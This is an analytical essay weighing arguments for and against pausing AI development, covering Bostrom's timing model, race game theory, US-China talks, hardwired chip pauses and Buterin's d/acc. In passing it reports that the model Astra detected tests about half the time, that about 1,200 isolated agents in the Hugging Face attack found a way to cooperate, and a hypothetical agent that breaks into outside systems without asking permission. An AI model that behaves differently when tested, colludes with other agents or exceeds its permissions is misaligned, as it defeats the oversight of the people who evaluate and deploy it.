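Risky surgery endangers only the patient, who can refuse it, whereas launching superintelligence would risk everyone's life at once. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He also doubts that people want what Bostrom's model assumes they want. He thinks most people would not accept a 95, 20 or even 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000.

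Bostrom discusses people's concern for each other. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren may want an earlier one for theirs, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. He also argues that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable have less to lose and less time to wait. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, it should launch sooner. This may be the most persuasive part of the humanitarian case, but nobody has asked poor people whether they want the gamble, and the argument doesn't show that they do.

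Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* examines what follows if only the interests of people now alive matter, a position philosophers call person-affecting. In the discussion below the paper, one reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim hope of immortality. The simple model does have this problem, because it implies that any gamble with more than about a 3 per cent chance of reaching 1,400 years is worth taking. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be one component of a better view.

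### Future generations

The calculation changes if people who don't yet exist count as much as people who do. At first this seems to favour speed. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that the local supercluster of galaxies has about 10^13 stars, and that each could support about 10^10 people. Each second of delay in settling it then loses more than ten trillion possible lives. For anyone who wants as many good lives as possible, speeding up technology even slightly looks better than almost any charity.

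Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the life they could support, while extinction loses all of it. If the usable period is a billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, and a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. If only people now alive count and AI would prevent every death, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk by 0.75 percentage points, which is several million times as much.

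Haggstrom writes that Bostrom's 2026 paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. But Bostrom had noted in 2003 that people who care only about existing lives would have to balance the risk of extinction against deaths from old age, and should give more weight to speed. In the 2026 paper, he works out that balance and leaves future generations aside.

The longtermist case for caution is weaker, however, if waiting is itself dangerous. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the one-off risk of launching AGI against the continuing risk of other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, which a safe superintelligence might prevent. If those other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, even for someone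 who cares mainly about the distant future. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent from AI. This is a better argument for speed than the one about trillions of lives lost each second, though it depends on an estimate of other dangers that nobody can make with confidence.

### If machines outlive us

Some accelerationists reply that the argument from future generations doesn't apply to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the Earth with no intelligent life, but AI systems that did so would presumably survive and could build a civilisation and settle the galaxies. On this view, extinction by AI would be a terrible disaster for the eight billion people alive now, but it wouldn't prevent a valuable future. The comparison is then between their deaths and the lives that faster medicine would save, which leads back to the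 0.75q threshold.

The reply identifies a real assumption, but it also relies on a strong one, that the machines would have experiences and aims worth valuing. Existential risk, as Bostrom also uses the term, covers lost prospects as well as extinction, so a universe full of machines with no experiences, or with aims nobody would value, would count as an existential catastrophe. Even if the machine civilisation were 99 per cent as good as a human one, human extinction would lose 1 per cent of the future's value. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of 100,000 years instead of ten million, which is still far longer than any pause PauseAI has in mind.

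The reply works only if, as far as anyone can tell, a future controlled by AI would be at least as good as one controlled by humans, which is disputed in the separate debate about AI successors. Its defenders add that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years. They say that almost no one would accept a ruinous war now for its supposed benefits in the distant future, and that AI policy should be no different. To show that a pause helps the far future, its supporters would have to show that it does more than delay an inevitable transition to AI control.

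This is a good reason to distrust the huge numbers on both sides, but it doesn't make the future irrelevant. A participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that extinction is one of the few events whose long-term effects are easy to predict, since a country whose people are all dead no longer exists. Someone who cares specifically about human descendants can rely on that prediction, whatever the machines do afterwards.

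### Whether medicine is short of intelligence

The argument depends on q, the share of deaths that AI would prevent, which is more uncertain than the formula suggests. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since the middle of the twentieth century, yet it still kills more than a million people a year, largely because patients are poor or get treatment late or not at all. Better science doesn't solve that problem, although a richer world might. Extreme poverty also persists, even though the world already produces enough to end it.

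Testing a new treatment takes years, partly because it takes years to see whether the treatment works in the body. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new medicines must pass clinical trials and then be widely distributed. He expects much more from superintelligence.

Slow trials weaken the argument less than they seem to. If every cure takes ten years to test, a one-year delay in AI still delays the cure by a year, and people die in the meantime. The argument would be weaker if progress were limited by a bottleneck that earlier AI couldn't remove, such as too few hospitals to run the trials or too little money to buy the drugs. An extra year of good ideas would then only add to the backlog. Accelerationists can answer that most drugs fail in human trials, so an AI that picked better candidates would save years without skipping any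 tests.

Some accelerationists also argue that the abilities that would let AI kill everyone should let it cure them too. If superintelligence could build molecular machines that wipe out humanity, it could probably build ones that repair cells. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects AI to have extreme powers only when it does harm. But harming people is often easier than healing them, because someone who engineers a virus doesn't have to run clinical trials or worry about side effects.

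### Whether narrower AI would be enough

Most opponents of the race to AGI are not calling for AI to be slowed in science and medicine. Fortune asked whether anyone seriously was when Andreessen published his manifesto. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very useful to biologists but can't run or attack a company. PauseAI wants to pause the most capable general systems, so a pause could leave tools like AlphaFold unaffected.

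For a pause, q should therefore measure only the share of deaths that general AI would prevent beyond those that permitted tools would prevent anyway. If superintelligence could prevent 80 per cent of deaths and narrow systems 50 per cent, q would be 30 per cent, and a year's pause would need to cut extinction risk by only 0.23 percentage points to break even.

Accelerationists doubt that narrow systems would come close to that. They argue that no amount of medical research money in 1925 would have produced MRI scanners, because the scanners also needed other industries, including plants that could liquefy helium on a large scale. General AI could speed up all of these industries at once, and that breadth makes it both useful and risky. The argument is probably right about ending ageing, which may need advances in many fields, but it is less convincing about the next few cancer drugs.

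In Bostrom's own model, the best time to launch AGI depends heavily on whether medicine can slow ageing without it. If people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years without AGI, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching. Most people now alive would still be alive then, and they would lose less by waiting 50 years for the extra safety than they would by waiting ten at present death rates. He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if AGI is decades away, but doesn't give it a probability.

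### Whether waiting lowers the risk

A delay that makes nobody safer isn't justified, even if q is small. Accelerationists argue that people made aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia safe by using them and studying the failures, and that halting development would mostly halt this learning. They add that language models have become better at doing what users want as companies have released more of them. During a pause spent on theory, researchers might learn very little about systems they haven't built.

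The record of ordinary technology is evidence, but it comes from failures that other people survived. Good behaviour in everyday conversations is also weak evidence about a system far more capable than its users. The agents that attacked Hugging Face show that models can behave badly when companies give them long tasks and powerful tools. People could still learn from failures during a slowdown, because they would keep using existing systems and researchers could keep studying them.

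Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* accepts that the risk of an AI takeover is higher if advanced AI comes soon, and that more time would help society deal with other problems caused by rapid AI progress. But Forethought expects authoritarian countries to control more of the future if advanced AI comes later, which could make survival worth less. Binder argues that selfish actors who value their own survival may accept riskier gambles than humanity should, so giving them better safety techniques may lead them to launch sooner instead of making everyone safer.

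The most important unknown is how fast safety work would proceed during a delay. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, and thinks AI would prevent every death, should favour a year's delay if it removes about a fifteenth of that risk. If AI would prevent only a third of deaths, removing about a forty-fifth is enough. Either reduction is modest for a year of good research, but nobody has measured how much a year of safety work reduces the risk.

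## The arguments that slowing down would fail or make things worse

Even if the benefits of a delay outweigh the lives lost to it, the delay can still be a bad idea if nobody can enforce it or if enforcing it does more harm than the AI would have done. Accelerationists argue that controlling AI would give too much power to governments and a few companies, that rivals would keep developing it anyway, and that a pause might never end.

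### Whether central control is more dangerous than AI

The argument about control runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone who alone controlled the most advanced AI could rule without other people's consent.
2. Regulation moves control of AI towards governments and the largest companies.
3. If many people and firms own competing AI systems, the systems keep one another in check, and customers reward the useful ones.
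4. Regulating AI is therefore more dangerous than leaving it free.

The fear of concentrated power is well founded. A dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. Someone who alone controlled a superintelligence might not need either. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also says that competition between companies helps prevent "a concentration of power".

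Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees. Rules can favour large companies even without corruption. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but more than most start-ups earn. Large companies also know the technology best, so officials ask them for help with the rules. OpenAI, for example, wants shared standards that rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It may be a good measure, but OpenAI already knows how its own models score on it.

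Legislators can spare small developers the cost of regulation by covering only the largest training runs, but big companies would still have influence over the rules. This risk of regulatory capture is a better objection to licensing than to a pause, because a pause wouldn't protect the leading companies as expensive licences would. Noahpinion, an economics blog, argues that a coordinated slowdown would hurt those companies because upstarts could catch up, and takes their support for one as a sign that they are sincerely afraid.

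A pause also differs from a state monopoly on superintelligence, because nobody has superintelligence during a pause. Governments would still need new powers to enforce a pause, and how intrusive those powers must be depends on how many chips it takes to train a dangerous model. If it takes hundreds of thousands, inspectors would only need to watch large data centres. If better methods cut the number to a few hundred, they would have to watch universities and small firms too, and the libertarian objection would become much stronger.

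### When the market pays for an unsafe feature

Companies lose business when their AI lets users down. In *AI #197*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, Zvi found OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, intelligent but in many ways less useful than before. He kept mostly using a competitor's model, which he couldn't have done if OpenAI had a monopoly. But users notice when AI harms them much sooner than they notice when it harms other people.

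Suppose two companies sell agents that write software. One agent asks a person for permission before touching any system outside its project. The other never asks, finishes sooner and saves each customer $1,000 more a month. It also has a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of breaking into someone else's system and doing $5 million of damage. The expected damage is $5,000 a month, five times the saving, but outsiders bear nearly all of it. Customers who compare price and speed will choose the agent that never asks, and the careful company will lose business until it removes its safeguard.

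Accelerationists can reply that the seller should have to pay for the damage. A company that had to cover the $5,000 in damage would raise its price or put the safeguard back. Liability works only when the damage is no more than the company can pay, and nobody could sue after human extinction. It also requires the state to write and enforce liability law, though not to run a licensing office.

Some evidence suggests that competition weakens safety in practice. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) cites OpenAI's safety framework, in which the company has said since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Before OpenAI released its model Astra, safety testers found that it could detect about half the time that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. They told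 OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. However, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". Companies do sometimes give up money for safety, but they do so against market pressure.

### When attack outruns defence

Competing AIs can check one another only if defenders can stop attackers, which they often can. For example, a company that uses AI to find flaws in its own software may fix them before anyone else uses AI to exploit them.

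Biological weapons are a harder case. Noahpinion describes a hypothetical nihilistic teenager who uses superintelligent AI to design a world-ending virus and orders it from a grey-market laboratory. A thousand well-behaved AIs could start work on a vaccine, but people would still need months to make and distribute it. Wider access also means more possible attackers. If 1,000 people could each release such a virus, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given year, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one release that year.

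Many biologists doubt that even superintelligent AI could design a virus like that without much better data. Noahpinion tells readers to ignore them, because experts on language and mathematics also underestimated AI. That seems too quick, because a computer can check a proof, but it takes experiments to find out whether a virus works in living bodies. Still, if the biologists are right, people are safe from such a virus because it is hard to design, not because AIs compete with each other.

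Encryption may already be a real example. Around the start of December 2026, the White House's cyber office and two American security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The facts were still unclear when Zvi reported this, but he took it as a warning that AI will break things people haven't thought of. If someone has found a faster way to break common encryption, defenders must replace it in millions of systems, while an attacker needs only the method. New encryption also can't protect old messages that someone has already copied. Zvi adds that such discoveries could be terrifying if closed American models didn't have a large lead. In this case, defenders would benefit from having AI that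 others lack, the opposite of what the argument for competition predicts.

Keeping AIs apart also doesn't guarantee that they will check one another. In the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to cooperate. They all belonged to one company, so this is only weak evidence about how rival companies' systems would behave.

The argument about central control succeeds only if defence keeps up with attack, those who cause harm are held responsible for it, people keep control of the competing systems, and no single system gets far ahead of the rest. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* argues that a permanent lead is unlikely. The first lab with a self-improving model might be a month or two ahead, but its rivals could hire its staff and find techniques to overtake it. If the lead is that short, the case for relying on competition is stronger, but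 losing the race is also much less frightening than accelerationists usually suggest.

### The race as a two-player game

The race argument is that someone will build superintelligence whatever any one company or country does, so slowing down only changes who builds it first. Noahpinion describes leading AI researchers as trapped in a "red queen's race", in which each lab tries to win because it trusts itself more than the others. The same blog calls China the main objection to slowing down in America. Some people fear a superintelligence under Chinese control more than superintelligence in general, while others think China can't be persuaded to stop.

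Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can show when this reasoning works. In a simple example, two players, A and B, can each slow down or race. Winning the race is worth 100 points, losing it 20, and a catastrophe that kills everyone 0. If both slow down, they share the benefits safely and get 60 points each. If at least one races, there is a chance p of catastrophe. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so each expects 60 points before allowing for the risk of catastrophe.

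With p at 10 per cent, the expected scores are as follows, with A's first:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| **A races** | 90, 18 | 54, 54 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B slows (90 against 60) or races (54 against 18). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 54, although each would get 60 if both slowed.

With p at 50 per cent, the scores change:

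| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **A races** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

This is an assurance game. A player who expects the other to race should still race, for a payoff of 30 rather than 10, but one who expects the other to slow down should slow down too, for 60 rather than 50. Neither gains by breaking an agreement the other keeps, but they may race anyway because they don't trust each other.

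The game changes when racing alone stops being better than sharing, which happens when:

100 × (1 − p) < 60

This is true if p is above 40 per cent. The threshold also depends on how much winning matters. If the loser would soon catch up, winning might be worth only 70 points and losing 50, which would make this an assurance game once p is above about 14 per cent. In a 2024 survey that Noahpinion cites, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 per cent, and the average was between 15 and 20. The survey didn't ask about the danger of racing, but its figures fall on both sides of 14 per cent, so people with ordinary views about the risk could disagree about which game they are in.

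A player also has to know what the other believes. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent will race whatever the other does, and a rival who puts it at 50 per cent will race too if they know this. Evidence of danger is therefore most useful when both players see it and each knows the other has seen it.

When the heads of AI companies say they would slow down if everyone did, they could be in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because players in both prefer joint restraint to a race. They would stay slow after learning that their rivals had slowed only if they were in an assurance game. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. A company in an assurance game would say this, but so would one in a prisoner's dilemma that wanted its rivals to stop first.

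If p is 10 per cent, the players face a prisoner's dilemma, and penalties are needed to stop them racing. A player gains 30 points by racing while the other slows, so an inspector with a 50 per cent chance of catching cheats would have to impose a penalty of more than 60 points. If p is 50 per cent, they face an assurance game and need only enough trust in each other. A player should slow down if the chance that the other will do the same is above 67 per cent. That threshold rises to 83 per cent for a player who thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as their own would be good, and so scores losing at −100 instead of 20. If p is 80 per cent and losing is worth 20, the threshold falls to 17 per cent. Inspections can therefore be less reliable when people think the race is more dangerous.

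Real players can also ask for evidence before they commit. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, favours a conditional pause, in which one lab stops, then resumes if the others don't follow. He says the difficulty is that the lab would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether the others had followed, and companies don't usually act on such evidence.

The players' interests can also differ from humanity's. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* considers a case in which safety work cuts the danger of launching AGI by 10 per cent a year, and other threats carry a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 per cent. In that case, humanity should wait until the danger from AGI falls to about 1 per cent. But a government that thinks it has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing everything it values to a rival should, by the same reasoning, launch when the danger is still about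 16 per cent.

### What China would do if America slowed down

The race argument assumes that if the leader slows down, its followers will keep the same pace. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges this. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The gap is this small partly because Chinese labs learn from American ones. They use distillation (training a model on another model's output), buy training materials that have become cheaper, and copy methods that American labs have already tested. ChinaTalk compares this to drafting in cycling, where the rider behind saves energy because the leader blocks the wind.

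The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation appears to help the Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months. The institute had little evidence to work from, and ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more.

If American labs kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the real gap between them might hardly change. Cutting computing power would shrink America's lead, but less than proportionally, because each further advance requires a multiple of the computing power that the last one did. If sixteen times the computing power gives a lead of 13 months, each of the four doublings adds a little over three months. American labs that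 gave up half their computing power would therefore lose about three months of their lead, other things being equal.

Copying American models may already be getting harder. Anthropic says its early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the safeguards last, a slowdown would do less to slow China, since Chinese labs would already be copying less, but America would have a longer lead to use for safety work. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) also recommends that careful companies use their lead this way if nobody can stop the race.

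None of this would support a complete American halt for ten years. Chinese labs would progress more slowly without American labs to follow, but they would eventually close a gap of about a year. So the United States could probably slow down for some months by itself, but a long pause would need China to join.

### The talks of 2026 and the problem of checking

After the US and Chinese presidents met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI. The White House planned the next exchange for no later than November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"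 dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists what the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected from the dialogue with China: shared methods for testing models before release, ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and direct warnings about serious incidents. The list includes no limit on training. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The talks therefore contradict the claim that the two countries can't cooperate on AI at all, but they don't show that either would slow down. Warnings and shared tests might help build the trust that an assurance game requires, but they wouldn't change the reward for racing in a prisoner's dilemma.

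A limit on training would also need a way to catch violators. More than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed one in October 2026, which they call a hardwired pause. Several of them explain in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that governments would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models and allow chips that can only run approved ones. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, discuss the design in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. These inference-only chips would restrict certain operations that training requires, so even a large number of them couldn't efficiently train a new model.

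The plan depends on the chip industry having few suppliers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. A cheat could train a small model on one computer without anyone noticing. But the researchers say that going significantly beyond today's frontier would require using hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and persuading the world that the chips were being used for something else.

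They think a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. If a frontier model needs 300,000 chips today and efficiency doubles every year, the same model will need about 9,400 in five years and about 300 in ten. Inspectors could probably find 300,000 chips but would struggle to find 300. Efficiency gains might slow during a pause, since fewer people could run large experiments, but they wouldn't stop.

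Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security firm Gladstone AI, are less hopeful. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris says that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it and nobody today has the technology to confirm that China has stopped. Yet the brothers expect Trump and Xi to negotiate a slowdown after a disaster that kills many people, and want the tools for enforcing it to be ready by then. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the American government, also recommends building technology to verify possible agreements. The Harrises' doubts are compatible with the hardwired plan, which would need time to replace the training chips that companies already own. Until then, inspectors would have to keep track of those chips.

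Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that an agreement to pause AI would fail, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. Five countries were recognised nuclear states when the treaty came into force, and four more have since acquired the bomb. But India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before testing a weapon. The article credits American military protection more than the treaty with stopping other countries. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, so nine is not a bad result, whatever caused it. A similar result might not be good enough for superintelligence, though, if a single violator could endanger everyone.

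The race argument succeeds only if rivals would keep going even when they could verify that others had stopped, and if no available penalty would change their minds. Winning must also bring a lasting advantage, and the winner must be able to control what it has built, because it doesn't matter much whether the United States or China builds a superintelligence that nobody can control.

### Whether a pause would become permanent

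A pseudonymous writer made the most direct case that a pause could not be undone on 30 November 2026. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues in these steps:

1. Two forces drive AI progress. Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips, works slowly, and rising investment works fast.
2. Investment depends on momentum. Money produces better models, and better models attract more money.
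3. A pause would break the momentum, and restarting the process would be difficult.
4. A pause would therefore probably cause an AI winter, a period in which funding and interest collapse, and leave only Moore's law to drive progress.
5. Never building superintelligence would be worse than the moderate existential risk of building it now.

The last step is wolajacy's claim that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", presumably because everyone now alive will otherwise die of something else. The wording reverses the title of a well-known book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

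As evidence that markets scare easily, wolajacy cites the crisis over Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Zvi recounts in *AI #196* that the market fell so far in November that President Trump intervened to reinstate Huang. Investors were certainly frightened, but the government quickly stepped in to calm them, and it might do the same during a pause, particularly one it had ordered itself.

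The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a winter would mean superintelligence is never built. If Moore's law goes on working, as the first step assumes, a winter would only delay it. When the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows a thousandfold in 20 years, even if investment doesn't rise. Preventing superintelligence would take something more, such as the collapse of the chip industry or a permanent ban. A 20-year delay would still do great harm, which has to be weighed against the danger of AI. If AI would prevent every death, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 15 percentage points to save more lives than were lost by waiting.

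Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. She says people won't forget about AI if it is so valuable. Grace admits that she may be missing something, and it may be that people can remember a technology and still not use it. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 and kept the ban for half a century. But biologists who stopped some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 agreed on safety rules and resumed within a few years, and a large industry grew out of their work. They knew what had to happen before they could resume, so a pause with stated conditions for ending it is probably less likely to become permanent than one without.

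Investment might also hold up better than wolajacy expects, because a pause on training would still let people use existing models. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a US-China pause. It argues that today's models are enough for years of innovation and growth once there are more data centres to run them. *Data-centre slowdown* notes that most businesses are adopting AI slowly and can't yet make full use of the newest models. A pause could also make some investments more attractive. According to the hardwired plan, few companies now want chips built for a single model because new models replace old ones so quickly, and a pause would solve that problem.

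Sales of existing AI may not be enough for investors who invested in the expectation of superintelligence. If share prices depend on the expectation that AI will do nearly all human work, a pause could cause a crash even while those sales keep rising. Nobody knows how much current investment depends on such hopes.

The winter argument and the race argument can't both apply to the same pause. If America pauses and China carries on, superintelligence still arrives, probably sooner than it would in a winter. If investment collapses everywhere, China doesn't carry on. An accelerationist can still argue that a pause would lead to one or the other.

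The winter argument succeeds only if a pause would cause a collapse in investment that lasted for generations and that governments and ordinary AI sales couldn't prevent. The risk of going ahead now would also have to be moderate, since even a permanent end to AI progress would be better than a launch that was very likely to kill everyone. And waiting would have to do little to reduce that risk.

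### Whether a pause would end with a sudden jump

Some people who worry about pauses fear that developers could make several advances at once when a pause ends. They expect companies to keep building data centres and researchers to keep finding better methods during the pause, creating a compute overhang, which is an unused capacity to train much more powerful AI.

If the supply of chips and the efficiency of training both double each year during a three-year pause, the effective computing power available to developers quadruples each year. When the pause ends, they could train a model with 64 times as much of it as before. Without the pause, they might have reached that level in six doublings, with a chance to notice trouble after each one, rather than in a single jump. A pause could therefore make the eventual transition more dangerous, unless safety research during those three years made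 up for the lost experience.

An AI winter would require investment to collapse, while an overhang would require it to continue, so the more likely a pause is to cause one, the less likely it is to cause the other. A short pause that everyone expects to end is more likely to produce an overhang, because companies would keep investing to be ready for when it ends. A pause with no expected end is more likely to produce a winter.

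The hardwired plan would reduce the overhang by replacing training chips with inference-only ones. Companies would then have to manufacture training chips again before starting large training runs, which would slow the restart. But better methods would still accumulate, and wolajacy's worry becomes more reasonable the slower the restart is. Governments could also lift the limit gradually by allowing training runs to double in size every six months. Developers would then need three years to reach the 64-fold increase, unless someone who already had the chips broke the agreement and made the whole increase at once.

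## Positions between full speed and a halt

Two proposals fall between full speed and a halt. Defensive acceleration (d/acc) would speed up work on protective technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones, and pacing would limit how fast the most capable AI systems improve. Rapid AI progress may not leave enough time for d/acc, and pacing requires rival companies to obey a limit that costs them money.

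### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin proposed d/acc in November 2023 in *My techno-optimism*, an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to Marc Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed with Andreessen that delaying technology is very harmful, but he thought AI was different enough from other technologies to deserve unusual care.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, argues that free societies do best where defence is easier than attack, as in Switzerland. Where attack is easier, he expects a period of war and then rule by the strongest. He therefore wants people to build technologies that make defence easier without giving more power to a central authority.

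His main example from biosecurity is an imaginary pandemic in 2042. A day after scientists sequence the virus, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it, and they expect open-source instructions for making a vaccine within weeks. The outbreak ends within two months, mostly because of air filters and because 60 per cent of people wear masks and stay at home when their testers alert them.

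For example, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filtered air halves that to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people then take precautions that prevent 60 per cent of the infections they would pass on, the number falls to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks. This approach requires no lockdown order, and air filters are not useful as weapons.

Buterin also recommends technologies for verification. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. Zero-knowledge proofs let people prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, so someone could prove they are over 18 without giving their date of birth.

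Buterin thinks that e/acc, even in a decentralised form, would leave attacks easy to carry out. People would then live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering to protect them and never giving up power. He adds that e/acc has no good answer to the danger that AIs will disempower humanity as a whole. He also distrusts central control because authorities can make serious mistakes, such as the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that Covid spreads through the air. He rejects a general slowdown too, because anyone who secretly breaks the rules gets ahead.

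Buterin's preference for spreading power out works only if nobody gets far ahead. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that exponential growth preserves the ratio between rivals, while faster-than-exponential growth widens it. Suppose two AI systems have strengths of 100 and 80. If both double every year, the first stays 25 per cent ahead. If each instead grows every year by a percentage equal to its current strength, they reach 4,200 and about 1,590 after three years, and the first is more than two and a half times as strong. Recursive self-improvement might produce this kind of growth.

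Defensive technology can also be hard to fund when, like clean air, it protects people who don't pay for it. Buterin has worked on quadratic funding, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A matching fund covers whatever the donations don't. A hundred people who give $1 each raise $10,000 for a project, but one person who gives $100 raises only $100. Buterin accepts the criticism that quadratic funding tends to become a popularity contest, and that important software few people notice may get nothing.

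### A tool that finds software flaws

D/acc is easy to apply to air filters but harder to apply to AI that finds flaws in software, because defenders need such AI to repair their systems and attackers can use it to break in. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter by employees of AI companies, Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, writes that agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. She cites two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, as evidence.

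Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an AI tool can find 95 of them. If the developers use the tool before release and fix all 95, an attacker with the same tool will probably miss the remaining five. But an attacker who uses it first may need only one of the flaws. Whether the tool helps defenders or attackers depends on who gets it first and how quickly they act.

Fixing a flaw also takes longer than finding it. If 90 per cent of a million computers install a repair within a month, 100,000 are still vulnerable, and an attacker can study the repair to learn what the flaw was. Rushed repairs can do damage too. Zvi, in *AI #195*, mentions a week in November 2026 when cyber incidents rose again. Most came with assurances that there had been no attack, and some were explained as crashes caused by hurried patches.

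For a tool like this, supporters of d/acc have to give up either some decentralisation or some defence. Giving it to defenders first means somebody has to decide who counts as a defender and keep everyone else out, which is the kind of central authority d/acc is supposed to avoid. Releasing it openly avoids this, but attackers then get it on the same day.

The idea works better for methods that prevent whole classes of flaws, such as formal verification and secure hardware, because they don't help attackers much. It is a good guide to which research to fund, but less helpful for deciding what to do about powerful tools that already exist. Replacing the world's old software would also take years.

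### What Buterin would do if time is short

AI safety researchers raised the objection Buterin found most compelling. They told him that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, so there would be no time to build all these defences without slowing AI down. He replied with one proposal on liability and another on computing power.

He would make users of AI liable for the harm it causes, because they decide how to use it. He expects this to favour AI that responds closely to its user over systems that act independently. Since many users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, he would also consider liability for the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service.

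He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to do serious harm. This would give every owner a reason to improve security. Liability seems reasonable for a cloud computing company, but harsh for a hospital that was itself attacked and had no money for better security.

Buterin prefers liability partly because specific rules go out of date. California's proposed SB-1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but he notes that DeepSeek's V3 model cost only $6 million. He also expects governments to exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster.

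If liability rules were not enough, Vitalik Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only if three international bodies all signed an authorisation each week. The signatures would authorise every machine at once, so nobody could exempt a favoured army or company. He thinks this would be fairer than the United States winning the race and then imposing limits on China.

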